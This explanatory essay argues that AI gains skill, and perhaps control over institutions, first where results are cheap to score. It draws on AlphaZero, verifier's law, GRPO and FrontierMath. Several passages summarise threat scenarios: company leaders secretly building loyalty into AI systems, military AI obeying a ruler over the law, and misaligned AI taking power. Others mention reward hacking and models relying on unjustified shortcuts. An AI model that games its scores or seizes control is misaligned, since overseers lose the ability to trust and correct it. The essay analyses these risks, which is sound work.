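# Why AI gains power first where results are easy to measure

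## The claim and its four steps

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems overtook people early in games, mathematics and much of programming, where a machine can easily judge an attempt, and later or not at all in work whose success is slow, disputed or rare. A chess program can play millions of games in a day and record the result of each. A government that adopts a constitution gets one attempt, during which the country changes, and its citizens may still disagree decades later about whether it worked. If AI becomes skilled first at whatever is easy to measure, then the institutions with the most measurable results may be the first in which AI systems, or the people who own and use them, come to make the decisions.

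A program can play chess games far faster than countries write constitutions. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports 44 million games in nine hours of training, or more than 1,300 a second. *The Constitutional Chronology* of the Comparative Constitutions Project, an academic database, covers the written constitutions of independent states since 1789. The project had catalogued 799 of them by March 2023, according to *Laws of the Lands* (Reshanov, 2023), and AlphaZero played that many games in about 0.6 seconds.

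Scholars have still learned something from those 799 attempts. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* that only half of constitutions last longer than nineteen years. Reshanov recounts that constitutions tended to last longer if they were flexible to amend and if the drafting process included the public or at least the country's minorities. But the data took two centuries to accumulate, and survival is a doubtful measure of success. Authoritarian governments write constitutions too, and a long-lived one may have lasted because it served a ruler well. Elkins and colleagues themselves ask how far endurance is desirable, whereas chess players agree that checkmate wins the game.

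### Learning from a score and learning from text

AlphaZero learns by reinforcement learning. The system makes attempts and receives a numerical score for each, and a training procedure then adjusts it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In AlphaZero, training changes a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. For any board position, the network gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how the game will end.

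The attempt is a game in which the program plays both sides. Before each move, it runs 800 simulations of how play might continue, guided by the network, and tends to choose the moves that those simulations explored most. The score comes from the rules of chess: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. If *v* is the network's estimate at some point in the game and *z* is the final result, the adjustment changes the network's values to shrink the squared error (*z* − *v*)² and to bring its move probabilities closer to the moves that the simulations favoured. The adjusted network then plays the next games. AlphaZero began with random moves and no knowledge of chess beyond the rules. Without anyone needing to look at its games, it was ahead of Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours.

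DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to generate those games, but judging them took very little computation. Easy scoring means that one can judge an attempt at a task quickly, automatically, reliably and many times over.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, begin with a different kind of training. Developers give the model a huge amount of human writing and adjust it until it predicts well what comes next. This training also reduces an error, but that error measures how far the model's prediction is from what a person wrote, regardless of whether the writer was right. Because people have written about nearly everything, a model can learn a good deal of law and medicine without anyone having to define success in either field.

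Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that imitation can make a system competent in many fields but probably cannot, on its own, take it past people in many of the important ones. A system that had copied the physicists of 300 years ago would, they say, reason in Newton's terms and would need experiments to get further. Training on human experts' ratings has a similar limit, because an expert will not reward a strategy whose merit she does not see. Silver and Sutton have spent their careers on reinforcement learning and are arguing for it, but one of their examples is hard to dismiss. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for mathematics, started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. It then generated 100 million more by working with software that accepts a proof only when every step is valid, and it became the first program to reach medal standard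 at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### Skill, a lead and control

An AI can be better than people at a task without controlling an institution, so this section distinguishes between skill, a lead and control. Skill is how well a person or a system does a task. A lead is a margin of skill that rivals cannot soon copy or buy. Control is the practical ability to settle what an institution does, including the ability to overrule or reverse a decision. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that came before AlphaZero, was so skilled that China's Go association gave it a professional rank of 9 dan, the highest there is (Plaat, 2026, *Learning to Play*). The rank gave it no say in how the association runs its affairs.

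Skill gives no one a lead when everyone can get it. If every law firm can rent the same model at the same price, all of them may draft better contracts, but none gains on the others. It is unclear whether AI developers will stay level in the same way. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, writes in its survey *Extreme power concentration* that the first company to automate AI research might gain a permanent lead, but that the acceleration might also fade and let others catch up. It adds that a lead doesn't by itself put anyone in charge of an institution, because the people who hold power now will fight to keep it.

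Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. A superior can always overrule her subordinate, but she will refrain if he is much better informed and their aims do not conflict too badly, because she risks picking something worse. In the paper's model, the superior learns enough to judge a case for herself with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. She chooses when she is informed and approves whatever he proposes when only he is informed. The subordinate therefore has real authority in a share (1 − *E*)*e* of cases.

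Now suppose the subordinate is an AI adviser that is always well informed, so that *e* = 1. An official who looks into nine cases out of ten herself leaves one in ten to the adviser. If her caseload grows until she can look into only one in ten, the adviser decides nine in ten, even though no law has changed and she can still overrule it whenever she likes. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that raise a subordinate's real authority, and an adviser that works quickly and around the clock is likely to create a lot of both. The official's right to reverse a decision matters only as long as she can find out which decisions to reverse.

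### The argument

With those terms in hand, the argument has four steps.

1. AI training improves fastest where a machine can score outcomes cheaply.
2. AI therefore passes human skill there first.
3. Where that skill gives a lead, whoever holds the lead gains control over decisions.
4. Control over institutions therefore shifts roughly in the order in which it becomes possible to score their results.

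Step 1 has well-known defenders among AI researchers. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* ties the ease of training a system to the ease of checking its answers, and Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), calls verifiability the most predictive feature of a task. Both were writing about what AI will be able to do, so the move to power in steps 3 and 4 needs separate support. Any of the four steps can fail without undermining the others.

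Step 1 would matter much less if nearly everything had a usable score, and Silver and Sutton come close to saying that it does. They see the world as full of signals that could serve as rewards, from costs and exam results to profits and energy use, and a health assistant might train on a user's heart rate, sleep and activity. On that view, a chess game differs from a clinic largely in which signals someone has set up as rewards. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give reasons for doubt in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Self-driving cars improved through much the same loop as AlphaZero, with better driving and better data each improving the other, but the loop took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last. Where new knowledge requires experiments on people or organisations, as with drugs or economic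 policy, they expect the social cost of experimenting to set hard limits. A health assistant can easily read a heart rate, but if it must try out its advice on living patients, it cannot make 44 million attempts in a few hours.

Step 2 is about AI overtaking people, and the history of games suggests that this depends less on scoring than one might expect. Go has been easy to score for as long as computers have existed, yet Go programs stayed at the level of a strong amateur for years. Plaat recalls that experts thought grandmaster play was still at least ten years away when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one in March 2016. The progress came from new methods under the same rules. A new search technique appeared in 2006, and from about 2013 neural networks ran fast enough on graphics processors to be useful in games.

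Chess gives another reason to doubt that the training score fully explains why AI overtakes people first in measurable work. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, twenty years before AlphaZero taught itself the game. Programs of Deep Blue's type judged positions by features that human grandmasters had helped to craft. A game that is easy to score is usually also small, closed and fully described by its rules, and those properties helped Deep Blue without any need for reinforcement learning.

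Step 3 moves the argument from performance to authority. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations even when AI is far more advanced, and they expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. 80,000 Hours describes ways around the people in charge. A small group with a large AI workforce might seize an institution, grow rich enough to bypass it, or erode everyone else's ability to see what is going on. The disagreement is over whether a lead can produce control without the consent of those who hold formal authority. The leader could also score well while losing what the score was meant to measure, a danger that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, warned of in 2019.

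Even if steps 1 to 3 hold, the order in step 4 may not. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* reports Karpathy's view that everything can be automated eventually and that verifiability mainly sets the order. That order applies to automation, and control may not follow it. A court could automate its filing, scheduling and transcription, which are all fairly easy to check, and leave every ruling to the judge. Control can also shift early where results are hard to measure. One scenario in 80,000 Hours is a coup by someone who commands enough military AI systems to take over a country. A national government's results are among the hardest to measure, but in that scenario control of the government changes all at once because it depended on an army.

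The "whoever" in step 3 could be the owner of an AI system, its user or the system itself, and 80,000 Hours describes a scenario for each. The leaders of an AI company might secretly build loyalty to themselves into systems that governments later deploy. A head of state might command military systems trained to obey that person ahead of the law. Or misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its makers did not intend, might take power for itself.

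The same question comes up in more routine settings. A city might rent a system to choose which buildings its inspectors visit, with violations found per visit as the score. If the city chose that score and can change it, the city has gained a better tool and perhaps some power over landlords. If the vendor sets the score and the city can't examine it, the vendor decides where the inspectors go. If after ten years neither can explain the list, and the inspectors who knew the buildings have retired, the system in practice determines which buildings are inspected, whether or not it has any aims.

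## What makes an outcome cheap to score

Chess and constitution-writing are extreme cases, and most work lies between them. In 2025 two AI researchers proposed conditions for telling where a task falls. Jason Wei claimed in his "verifier's law", published in July, that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes a few seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions are easy to rank by quality.

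Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a shorter list that November in *Verifiability* (2025). He asks how far an AI can "practice" a task, which requires being able to start a new attempt (he calls this resettable), make many attempts (efficient) and score each one automatically (rewardable). He compares this with 1980s computing, which automated work that programmers could specify step by step, such as bookkeeping. Developers can train a neural network without knowing the steps, but they need a way to recognise success.

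Wei's conditions are mostly about checking a result, while Karpathy's are mostly about attempting the task. A task has to meet both kinds. For example, a nurse can measure a patient's blood pressure in a minute but cannot return him to his condition before he took the drug. Merging the two lists gives five properties.

- Competent judges agree on what counts as success. Much of politics fails here, because people who want different things will judge the same result differently.
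- The result comes quickly. Wei's example of a failure is a new diet of bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to propose and years to test.
- Anyone can repeat the attempt cheaply from the same starting point. This rules out wars, mergers and changes of currency.
- A machine can give the score without asking a person. An essay from O'Reilly, a technology publisher, describes how the software developer Tim Bray read an AI-written biography of himself and found many subtle errors that only he would have noticed. The facts were checkable, but only by contacting Tim Bray.
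- The score is reliable, meaning that better attempts get better scores. Luck can spoil this, as with one day's trading profit, and so can a score that measures the wrong thing. More attempts average out luck, but they do nothing about a wrong measure.

Wei's condition about ranking is more a help than a requirement. One of his examples is to find the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of a fixed size. A slightly smaller outer hexagon gets a slightly better score, so a program can improve in small steps. A password is also quick to check, but a guess with one wrong character fails just as completely as a random one, so a learner gets almost no useful information from a failed guess.

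The law is looser than its name suggests, because neither ease of training nor verifiability has a unit, so "proportional" can only mean that they rise together. Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks (standard tests of AI) that researchers have proposed. He also notes that a benchmark that is hard to check would be unlikely to become popular, so the record contains few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, attributes AI's uneven abilities to some combination of what is verifiable and what the AI companies care about, because a company must still decide that a task is worth the cost of setting up practice for the AI.

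### Counting and checking

Measuring something means putting a number on it, while verifying an attempt means establishing whether it achieved its goal. Karpathy's list of verifiable tasks mixes the two, since it puts the time people spend watching videos next to mathematics and code. A video site can record viewing time to the second. That number shows whether a recommendation worked if the site's goal is to keep people watching, but it is only a proxy, a measured stand-in for the goal, if the site wants viewers to be glad they watched. The city that scores its building inspectors by violations found per visit has the same problem, because it presumably wants safe buildings.

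A computer can record clicks on an advertisement instantly and accurately, but the advertiser wants to know whether the campaign brought in more money than it cost, and that is harder to measure. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 large field experiments with American retailers and brokerages, most of which reached millions of customers. Even with proper experiments and detailed sales records, the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. With an interval that wide, a campaign with a measured return of 20% might really have lost 30% or gained 70%.

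People can also make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand. Wei points out that anyone with the answer key can mark a competition mathematics problem, and that a good set of test cases saves a programmer from reading every solution. But an answer key exists only for problems that somebody has already solved. Kim, in *rethinking verifiability*, therefore separates tasks that come with a check, such as a coding problem supplied with tests, from tasks for which only related practice problems have known answers. An AI trained on many marked exercises may well be good at a new one, but nobody can mark its work on the new one against a known answer.

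### Whether checking is easier than producing

Checking a sudoku is easier than solving it, but Wei doesn't claim that checking is generally easier than producing. He says that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. If checking were generally easier, as is commonly believed, the verifier's law would cover most kinds of work.

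In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth argues that a selected set of examples underlies the belief that checking a solution is easier than finding one. The belief often comes from people who have thought about NP, which is roughly the class of computer science problems whose proposed solutions are easy to verify. Finding a solution to these problems is widely thought to be harder than checking one, but the class leaves out problems whose solutions are hard to check. Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop.

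Several commenters replied that the example leaves out what the checker can ask the producer to supply. One said that "verify" here means checking a proof that comes with the solution, and that the checker can send back any program whose proof is too hard to follow. Another commenter, supporting Wentworth's point, noted that multiplying two large primes is easy, while telling from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors is very hard. But the check becomes quick if the producer also hands over the two primes.

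The commenters also disagreed about software security. Showing that a program has no security holes is very hard, because the checker must consider everything an attacker might try, but confirming a hole that someone has pointed out is usually much easier. One commenter thought this was enough to make delegation useful, since other AI systems could look for the holes. Wentworth answered that people would mostly not know about flaws they could not recognise even when shown them, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that there are none.

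In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth extends the argument to ordinary purchases. He believes most of the goods in his house are bad in ways he did not notice when he bought them, and that manufacturers have little reason to fix what buyers don't notice. He guesses Paul Christiano would consider such cases exceptions. In the comments, Wentworth says he could not write down a test for whether a refrigerator is the best one for him by his own long-term values. He also imagines a product that works only if all 100 workers do their part correctly. If it fails, the worker who built one connector may never learn whether the connector caused the failure.

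One commenter objected that buyers don't need the best possible refrigerator. Their time is limited, and they do well if the purchase improves their lives, even if a long investigation would turn up something better. This seems right about shopping, but it is less reassuring about training, which pushes the system toward whatever passes the check, including attempts with flaws the check misses.

The claim that AI improves fastest where results are easy to score depends little on who is right about checking in general, because AI developers can choose tasks that are easy to check, and Wentworth accepts that there are many. The dispute matters more for how much work is easy to score. If Wentworth is right, much valuable work has no easy check to set up, because the people who want the work done don't know what to look for.

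### How many attempts it takes

Even when a score is perfectly clear, a developer may need many attempts to find out which of two methods is better. Suppose the developer tries an old and a new version *n* times each and compares their average scores. If σ is the standard deviation of a single attempt (how much scores typically vary), luck makes each average vary by about σ/√*n*, and the difference between the averages by about √2 × σ/√*n*.

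Let δ be the true improvement. To detect it reliably, the developer needs δ to be about 2.8 times as large as the variation due to luck. Of that 2.8, 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real improvement. Solving for *n* gives 2 × 2.8² × σ²/δ², or roughly

*n* ≈ 16σ²/δ²

attempts per version. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, call this a widely adopted rule of thumb. It implies that an improvement half as large takes four times as many attempts to detect.

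A game program might win 50% of its games against some opponent, and a new version 51%. If each game is either won or lost, the variance σ² is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of winning, so here it is about 0.25. The rule gives 16 × 0.25/0.01², or 40,000 games for each version. AlphaZero played 40,000 games in about half a minute of its training.

The developers of Stockfish, the chess program that AlphaZero overtook, can test new ideas on tens of thousands of processor cores. They have also found ways to need fewer games. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, the testing system scores games in pairs, which gets more information from each game, and it uses a sequential test that ends as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

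Comparing two versions of an advertisement takes more attempts. If 2.0% of the people who see the old version click on it and 2.1% click on the new one, the variance is only about 0.020, but the difference is a tenth as large as in the chess example. The result is 16 × 0.020/0.001², or about 320,000 showings per version. A large website can manage that, but the rule assumes that showings are independent, and the same person may see an advertisement several times. Zhou and colleagues at Apple describe a test that would have taken one week according to the usual formula, but needed four weeks once they allowed for repeated visits by the same users.

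An advertiser who wants to detect a rise in sales needs a much larger test. Lewis and Rao found that the standard deviation of sales per person was commonly ten times the mean, because most people buy nothing and a few buy a lot. To detect a 1% increase in sales, the rule then requires 16 × 10²/0.01², or 16 million people per version. Scoring a campaign by sales can therefore cost far more than scoring it by clicks.

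Investors judge a trading strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which O'Connor's *Revisiting Hypothesis Testing with the Sharpe Ratio* defines as the average return above cash divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. A strategy that beats cash by an average of 10 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points, has a yearly ratio of 1. Statisticians commonly ask for a t-statistic (the average divided by its standard error) of about 2 before they believe a result is more than luck. *Sharpe Ratio* (2023) explains that the t-statistic equals the Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of periods. This strategy therefore takes about four years to reach 2.

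Even four years is optimistic, because a strategy whose true ratio is 1 then has only about an even chance of passing the test. An 80% chance takes nearly eight years. Using daily returns doesn't shorten the wait, because the daily ratio is proportionally smaller. If returns follow a bell curve, the strategy beats cash on only 52 or 53 days in every 100, compared with 50 for a trader with no skill. The calculation also assumes that the market stays the same throughout. *a statistical significance story in finance* gives this as the reason people in finance tend to ignore the usual threshold. But a very fast strategy with a yearly ratio of 4 would reach a t-statistic of 2 in three months.

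National policy offers very few attempts. Central banks change interest rates often, but usually in response to the economy, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a change from its cause. If a bank perfectly offset every disturbance, it would move rates constantly while output stayed flat, so interest rates would appear to have no effect. Romer and Romer (2023), in *Does Monetary Policy Matter?*, therefore searched the records of the Federal Reserve's policy meetings for major changes made for reasons other than current or expected output. They found ten between 1946 and 2016, or about one every seven years.

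Ten cases were still enough to detect large effects. Romer and Romer estimate that a deliberate tightening raises unemployment by 1.6 percentage points and lowers real output by 4.4%, and both effects are statistically strong. Large effects need fewer trials because the number required is inversely proportional to δ², the square of the effect size. But it took seventy years of records to establish that monetary policy works at all, and finding out whether one sensible policy is slightly better than another would take far longer.

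### Eight tasks compared

The table applies the five properties to eight tasks.

| Task | Agreement on success | Time to a result | Repeatable | Automatic score | Reliability of one result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess game | Complete | Seconds or minutes between programs | Millions of times | Yes | Exact for the game, weak for skill |
| Formal proof | Complete once someone has stated the theorem | Usually seconds or minutes | Freely | Yes | Very high |
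| Code with tests | High for what the tests cover | Seconds or minutes | Freely | Yes | As good as the tests |
| Advertisement | High | Seconds for a click, weeks for sales | Hundreds of thousands of showings | Yes | Fair for clicks in bulk, poor for profit |
| Trade | High | Seconds to years | Only as new market data arrive | Yes | Very low |
| Medical treatment | High for survival, lower for quality of life | Days to decades | On new patients, within ethical limits | Partly | Low for one patient, good in a large trial |
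| Legal judgment | Often disputed | Months or years | Hardly ever | No | Low |
| Diplomatic strategy | Disputed | Years or decades | No | No | Very low |

Tests rarely cover everything a user wants, so code is harder to score than its place near chess in the table suggests. Karpathy built an app, MenuGen, whose users signed in with a Google account and paid through a separate company, Stripe. The AI agent that wrote the code matched payments to accounts by email address. A test that used the same address for both would have passed, even though a customer who used two different addresses could have paid and received no credits. Wentworth argues more generally that specifying what a program should do, precisely enough for a machine to check, is often as much work as writing the program.

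By the same rule, a trial of a treatment that lowers the five-year death rate from 10% to 9% needs about 14,000 patients in each group, which is fewer attempts than the game program needed. The trial is slow and expensive because each attempt involves a sick person and takes five years. Doctors can treat all the patients at once, but they can't shorten the five years. They can instead measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure, but then the result depends on how well that measure predicts survival.

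A legal judgment has no agreed answer to compare it with. It's easy to count how often higher courts overturn a judge, but the count only shows whether other judges agreed, and they could be wrong too. Wentworth cites the unreliability of juries as evidence that ordinary people often can't tell which of two lawyers has the better argument. One commenter replied that juries might instead be unreliable because courts explain the criteria badly or jurors ignore them. It would be hard to find out which explanation is right, because the usual evidence of a jury's mistake is someone else's opinion of the same case.

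Karpathy thinks that "almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent" and suggests a panel of AI judges could score writing. A panel could also score legal opinions, which would make the scoring quick, automatic and repeatable, three of the five properties. But lawyers could still disagree about what makes a decision just, and the score would be reliable only if the panel's preferences were sound.

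Diplomacy is even harder to score. A foreign ministry could have AI systems negotiate with one another a million times in a simulation and count the treaties they reach, but the result would depend on how well the simulation represented the other governments. Real negotiations can't be rerun, and the other side changes its behaviour once it sees the strategy. Like Wentworth's connector-builder, diplomats have no sure way to tell whether their part of the work failed if war breaks out. They also can't tell, when peace holds, whether there would have been a war without them.

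## How a cheap score becomes skill

A score shows how good an attempt was but not why. An AlphaZero game lasts dozens of moves and ends with a single score. A −1 doesn't show whether the losing side went wrong on move 9 or move 40. To improve the next attempt, training has to identify which parts of the last one led to the score.

### Self-play in games

AlphaZero trains its network on the results of its own search. The move it finds with 800 simulations is usually better than the network's first guess, so that move becomes the training target. This lets the network learn from every position in the game, even though the rules score only the last one. In later games the search starts from better guesses and finds better moves with the same 800 simulations, and those moves become the new targets.

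The network learns from the search and the search relies on the network, so both could end up making the same mistake. The rules limit how long that can last, because if the network overrates a type of position, lost games will lower its estimate.

This is also why a program can surpass the people it might have learned from. A program trained to predict experts' moves is marked wrong when it finds a better one, whereas self-play rewards any move that leads to more wins, even if nobody has ever played it. AlphaZero also rediscovered a good deal of human knowledge. Silver and colleagues found that it came to play each of the twelve most popular human openings without having seen them. It then won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

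Self-play also supplies an opponent of the right strength. A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game, so she can't learn from the results which of her habits are worse. AlphaZero began with random moves, but so did its opponent, so some early games ended in a win. As the program improved, the opponent improved at the same rate.

Earlier chess programs gained much less skill from the same score. NeuroChess, from 1995, learned to predict the final result of games and won 13% of its games against another program, GnuChess. Giraffe, from 2015, trained by self-play and reached roughly the level of an international master, a rank below grandmaster. As in Go, the rules stayed the same while learning methods and computers improved.

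### Verifiable rewards for language models

A mathematics question has no opponent, so developers must score a language model's answer another way. They often use a verifiable reward, a training score that a fixed check computes without human or model opinion. The check might run a program's tests or compare an answer with the known correct one.

A common way to learn from such scores is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. In 2025, DeepSeek used it to train R1-Zero, a language model that went straight from predicting text to reinforcement learning. The "policy" is how the model chooses its next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model makes a "group" of attempts at the same question, and GRPO compares each attempt's score with the scores of the others.

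Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question and gets three right. Each correct attempt scores 1 and each wrong one 0, so the mean is 3/8, or 0.375. The standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484. GRPO gives each attempt a weight *A*, which is its score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

- correct attempt: (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ +1.29
- wrong attempt: (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ −0.77

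Training then makes the tokens in the three correct attempts more likely and those in the five wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these weights. The weights add up to zero (3 × 1.29 ≈ 5 × 0.77). The group's mean serves the same purpose as the network's estimate *v* in AlphaZero, because it indicates how well the model could be expected to do on this question.

A rare success gets a larger weight. If one of the eight attempts is correct, its weight is +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. If seven are correct, each gets +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. The size of the original score makes no difference. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and three right answers out of eight would still produce weights of +1.29 and −0.77.

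Every token in an attempt gets the same weight, so training on a correct solution that contains a wrong turn makes the wrong turn more likely too. Wrong turns appear more often in failures than in successes, so these errors partly cancel over many attempts. GRPO also limits how much the model can change in response to one group. Let *r* be a token's new probability divided by its old one, and let ε be a small number such as 0.2. Raising *r* above 1 + ε for a token in a good attempt does not improve the training objective any further, and neither does lowering *r* below 1 − ε for a token in a bad attempt.

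Zeng and colleagues at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, trained models for up to about 700 rounds, each with 128 questions and 16 attempts per question. That is up to about 1.4 million attempts, roughly a thirtieth of the number of chess games AlphaZero played. Their models could manage with fewer attempts partly because they had already learned from text.

### Groups that teach nothing

If all eight attempts are right, the mean score is 1 and every attempt is exactly average, so each gets a weight of zero and the model doesn't change. The same happens if all eight are wrong. The developer still learns something about the model, but has used the compute for eight attempts without improving it.

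Zeng and colleagues removed such questions beforehand. They took a public collection of more than 230,000 science and mathematics questions, had an existing model try each one eight times, and dropped those it always got right or always got wrong. They kept 125,798, so nearly half of the collection was too easy, too hard or faulty.

If the model has a chance *p* of solving a question, a group of eight attempts contains both right and wrong ones with probability 1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸. That is 99% for a question the model solves half the time and 57% for one it solves a tenth of the time. When the chance falls to one in a thousand, the model can learn from only about 0.8% of groups. When it is zero, the model can't learn from any of them, even with a perfect check, because every attempt is wrong.

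Training a model on an easily computed score improves its skill only where it already succeeds now and then. A language model's first successes come largely from what it learned from human writing. Zeng and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that whether a model starts to reason while training on a score depends heavily on the text it learned from beforehand. They note that most writing with a lot of explicit reasoning is about science and mathematics.

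As a model gets better at questions it solves one time in five, it may begin to solve some that it never solved before, and it can then train on those. AlphaZero also improved gradually, but its opponent grew stronger automatically, whereas a language model's developer has to find suitably harder questions each time all of the model's attempts at the current ones are correct.

### Choosing what to score

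Scoring only the final answer takes little work and lets the model work out its own method. R1-Zero's training scored only the answer and the layout of the response, yet the model learned to work step by step, review its reasoning and go back when a line of thought failed. Nobody had to define good reasoning, because attempts that contained it reached the right answer more often.

The drawback is that a correct answer earns full marks even when the argument for it is poor. This has happened on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and a computer awards 1 point or 0 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports that AI systems had solved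 three problems in the hardest level, Tier 4, when Epoch released it, and that those solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models had not justified. It also reports that Jay Pantone, a mathematician who wrote one of the problems, had seen earlier AI systems look for numerical shortcuts instead of solving it as he had.

Scoring each step would catch a gap in the argument, but something has to judge the steps. In a formal proof, the proof checker does this with little computation. In ordinary prose, a person or another AI has to read every line. Paying a person to do this is expensive, and using an AI makes the score depend on a model's opinion. The judge may also mark down a valid step that she doesn't recognise, which can bring back the limit that self-play escaped.

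Developers also choose how often to give a score. A sparse score comes once, at the end of the attempt, and becomes less useful as tasks get longer. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and can't correct its errors, it will complete a 20-step task 12% of the time, which is enough for training, but a 100-step task only about once in 38,000 attempts. In almost every group of eight attempts at the longer task, all eight would fail, even though the model performs most steps correctly.

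A dense score gives credit for partial success. Suppose a program has to pass ten tests, and none of the model's eight attempts passes them all. If the developer scores only complete success, the weights are all zero and the model has nothing to learn from. If she scores the number of tests passed, and one attempt passes six while the others pass two each, the best attempt gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38, the same weights as for one right answer among eight. But the four extra tests may have been the easy ones, and the best attempt may have taken an approach that can never pass the rest. A dense score works well only if partial success tends to lead to full success. The more it rewards other things, the easier it becomes for the model to raise its score in ways that do not serve the goal, which is called reward hacking.

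### Building a place to practise

To learn from a mathematics question with a known answer, a model needs little more than the question and a way to check its response. An AI learning to handle insurance claims also needs the claims, the software that clerks use and a way to start again after each attempt. Developers call such a set-up an environment. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) used AI models to rate how feasible it would be to build an environment for each of 17,951 tasks in an official database of American occupations. The ratings covered eight features, including how a result can be verified, how cheaply software can imitate the setting, how often feedback arrives and whether the work leaves a product someone can inspect.

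About 44% of the tasks scored zero because they need a body. On average, the rest were rated most favourably for software access and inspectable products, and least favourably for verification and the variety of cases. An AI can often get into the software and produce a document, but checking automatically whether the document is any good is harder. An AI made these judgements of feasibility. Three different models ranked occupations very similarly, which shows that the ratings are consistent, but not that anyone could build the environments at a sensible price.

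AI companies are nevertheless trying to train AI to do a lot of office work. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite press reports from 2025 and 2026 on three approaches. OpenAI reportedly expects AI systems to train on recordings of professionals doing their work. Meta has begun to capture its employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screenshots to train agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Startups build virtual workplaces where AI companies can train a system to do a whole white-collar job. Each workplace has an email inbox, a Slack account for messages, coding tools and a web browser.

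A recording shows what an employee did, but doesn't by itself show whether it was right. A model could learn from it by imitation, as it learns from text. To use it for reinforcement learning, the developer still has to recreate the situation so that the model can act differently, and then score what happens. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink point out that this is worth the money only if the wages saved cover the cost of the environment.

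FrontierMath shows how much work a dependable check can take. For each Tier 4 problem, professors and postdoctoral researchers typically spent several weeks on a small piece of research, then condensed it into a question that a computer could mark. Even so, Epoch had to correct or remove problems in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the whole collection. A wrong answer key would do more harm in a training set than in a test, because training would push the model away from correct solutions.

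### Mathematics in 2025 and 2026

Tier 4 came out on 11 July 2025, and the best AI system solved about 5% of it. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gives a score of 6.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini a few days later. Epoch wrote at the time that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved Pantone's problem, the only one that no AI had solved before. Pantone said that this time the solution was close to his own.

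The two scores come from slightly different tests. Epoch's June 2026 revision corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7, which left 43. A correct answer to a problem with a wrong answer key would have scored 0 before the revision and 1 after it. But this can explain only part of the rise. Even if AI systems had already solved all 12 corrected problems in July 2025, their score, including the three they had officially solved, would have been 15 out of 43, or about 35%.

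OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has access to some of the problems, but there is no sign that an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored higher by training on the answers. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI held 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems along with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the ones OpenAI had not seen, though the difference is not statistically significant.

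The Riemann hypothesis had no answer key. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the zeta function is zero only at some well-understood points and on one particular line. If so, the number of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

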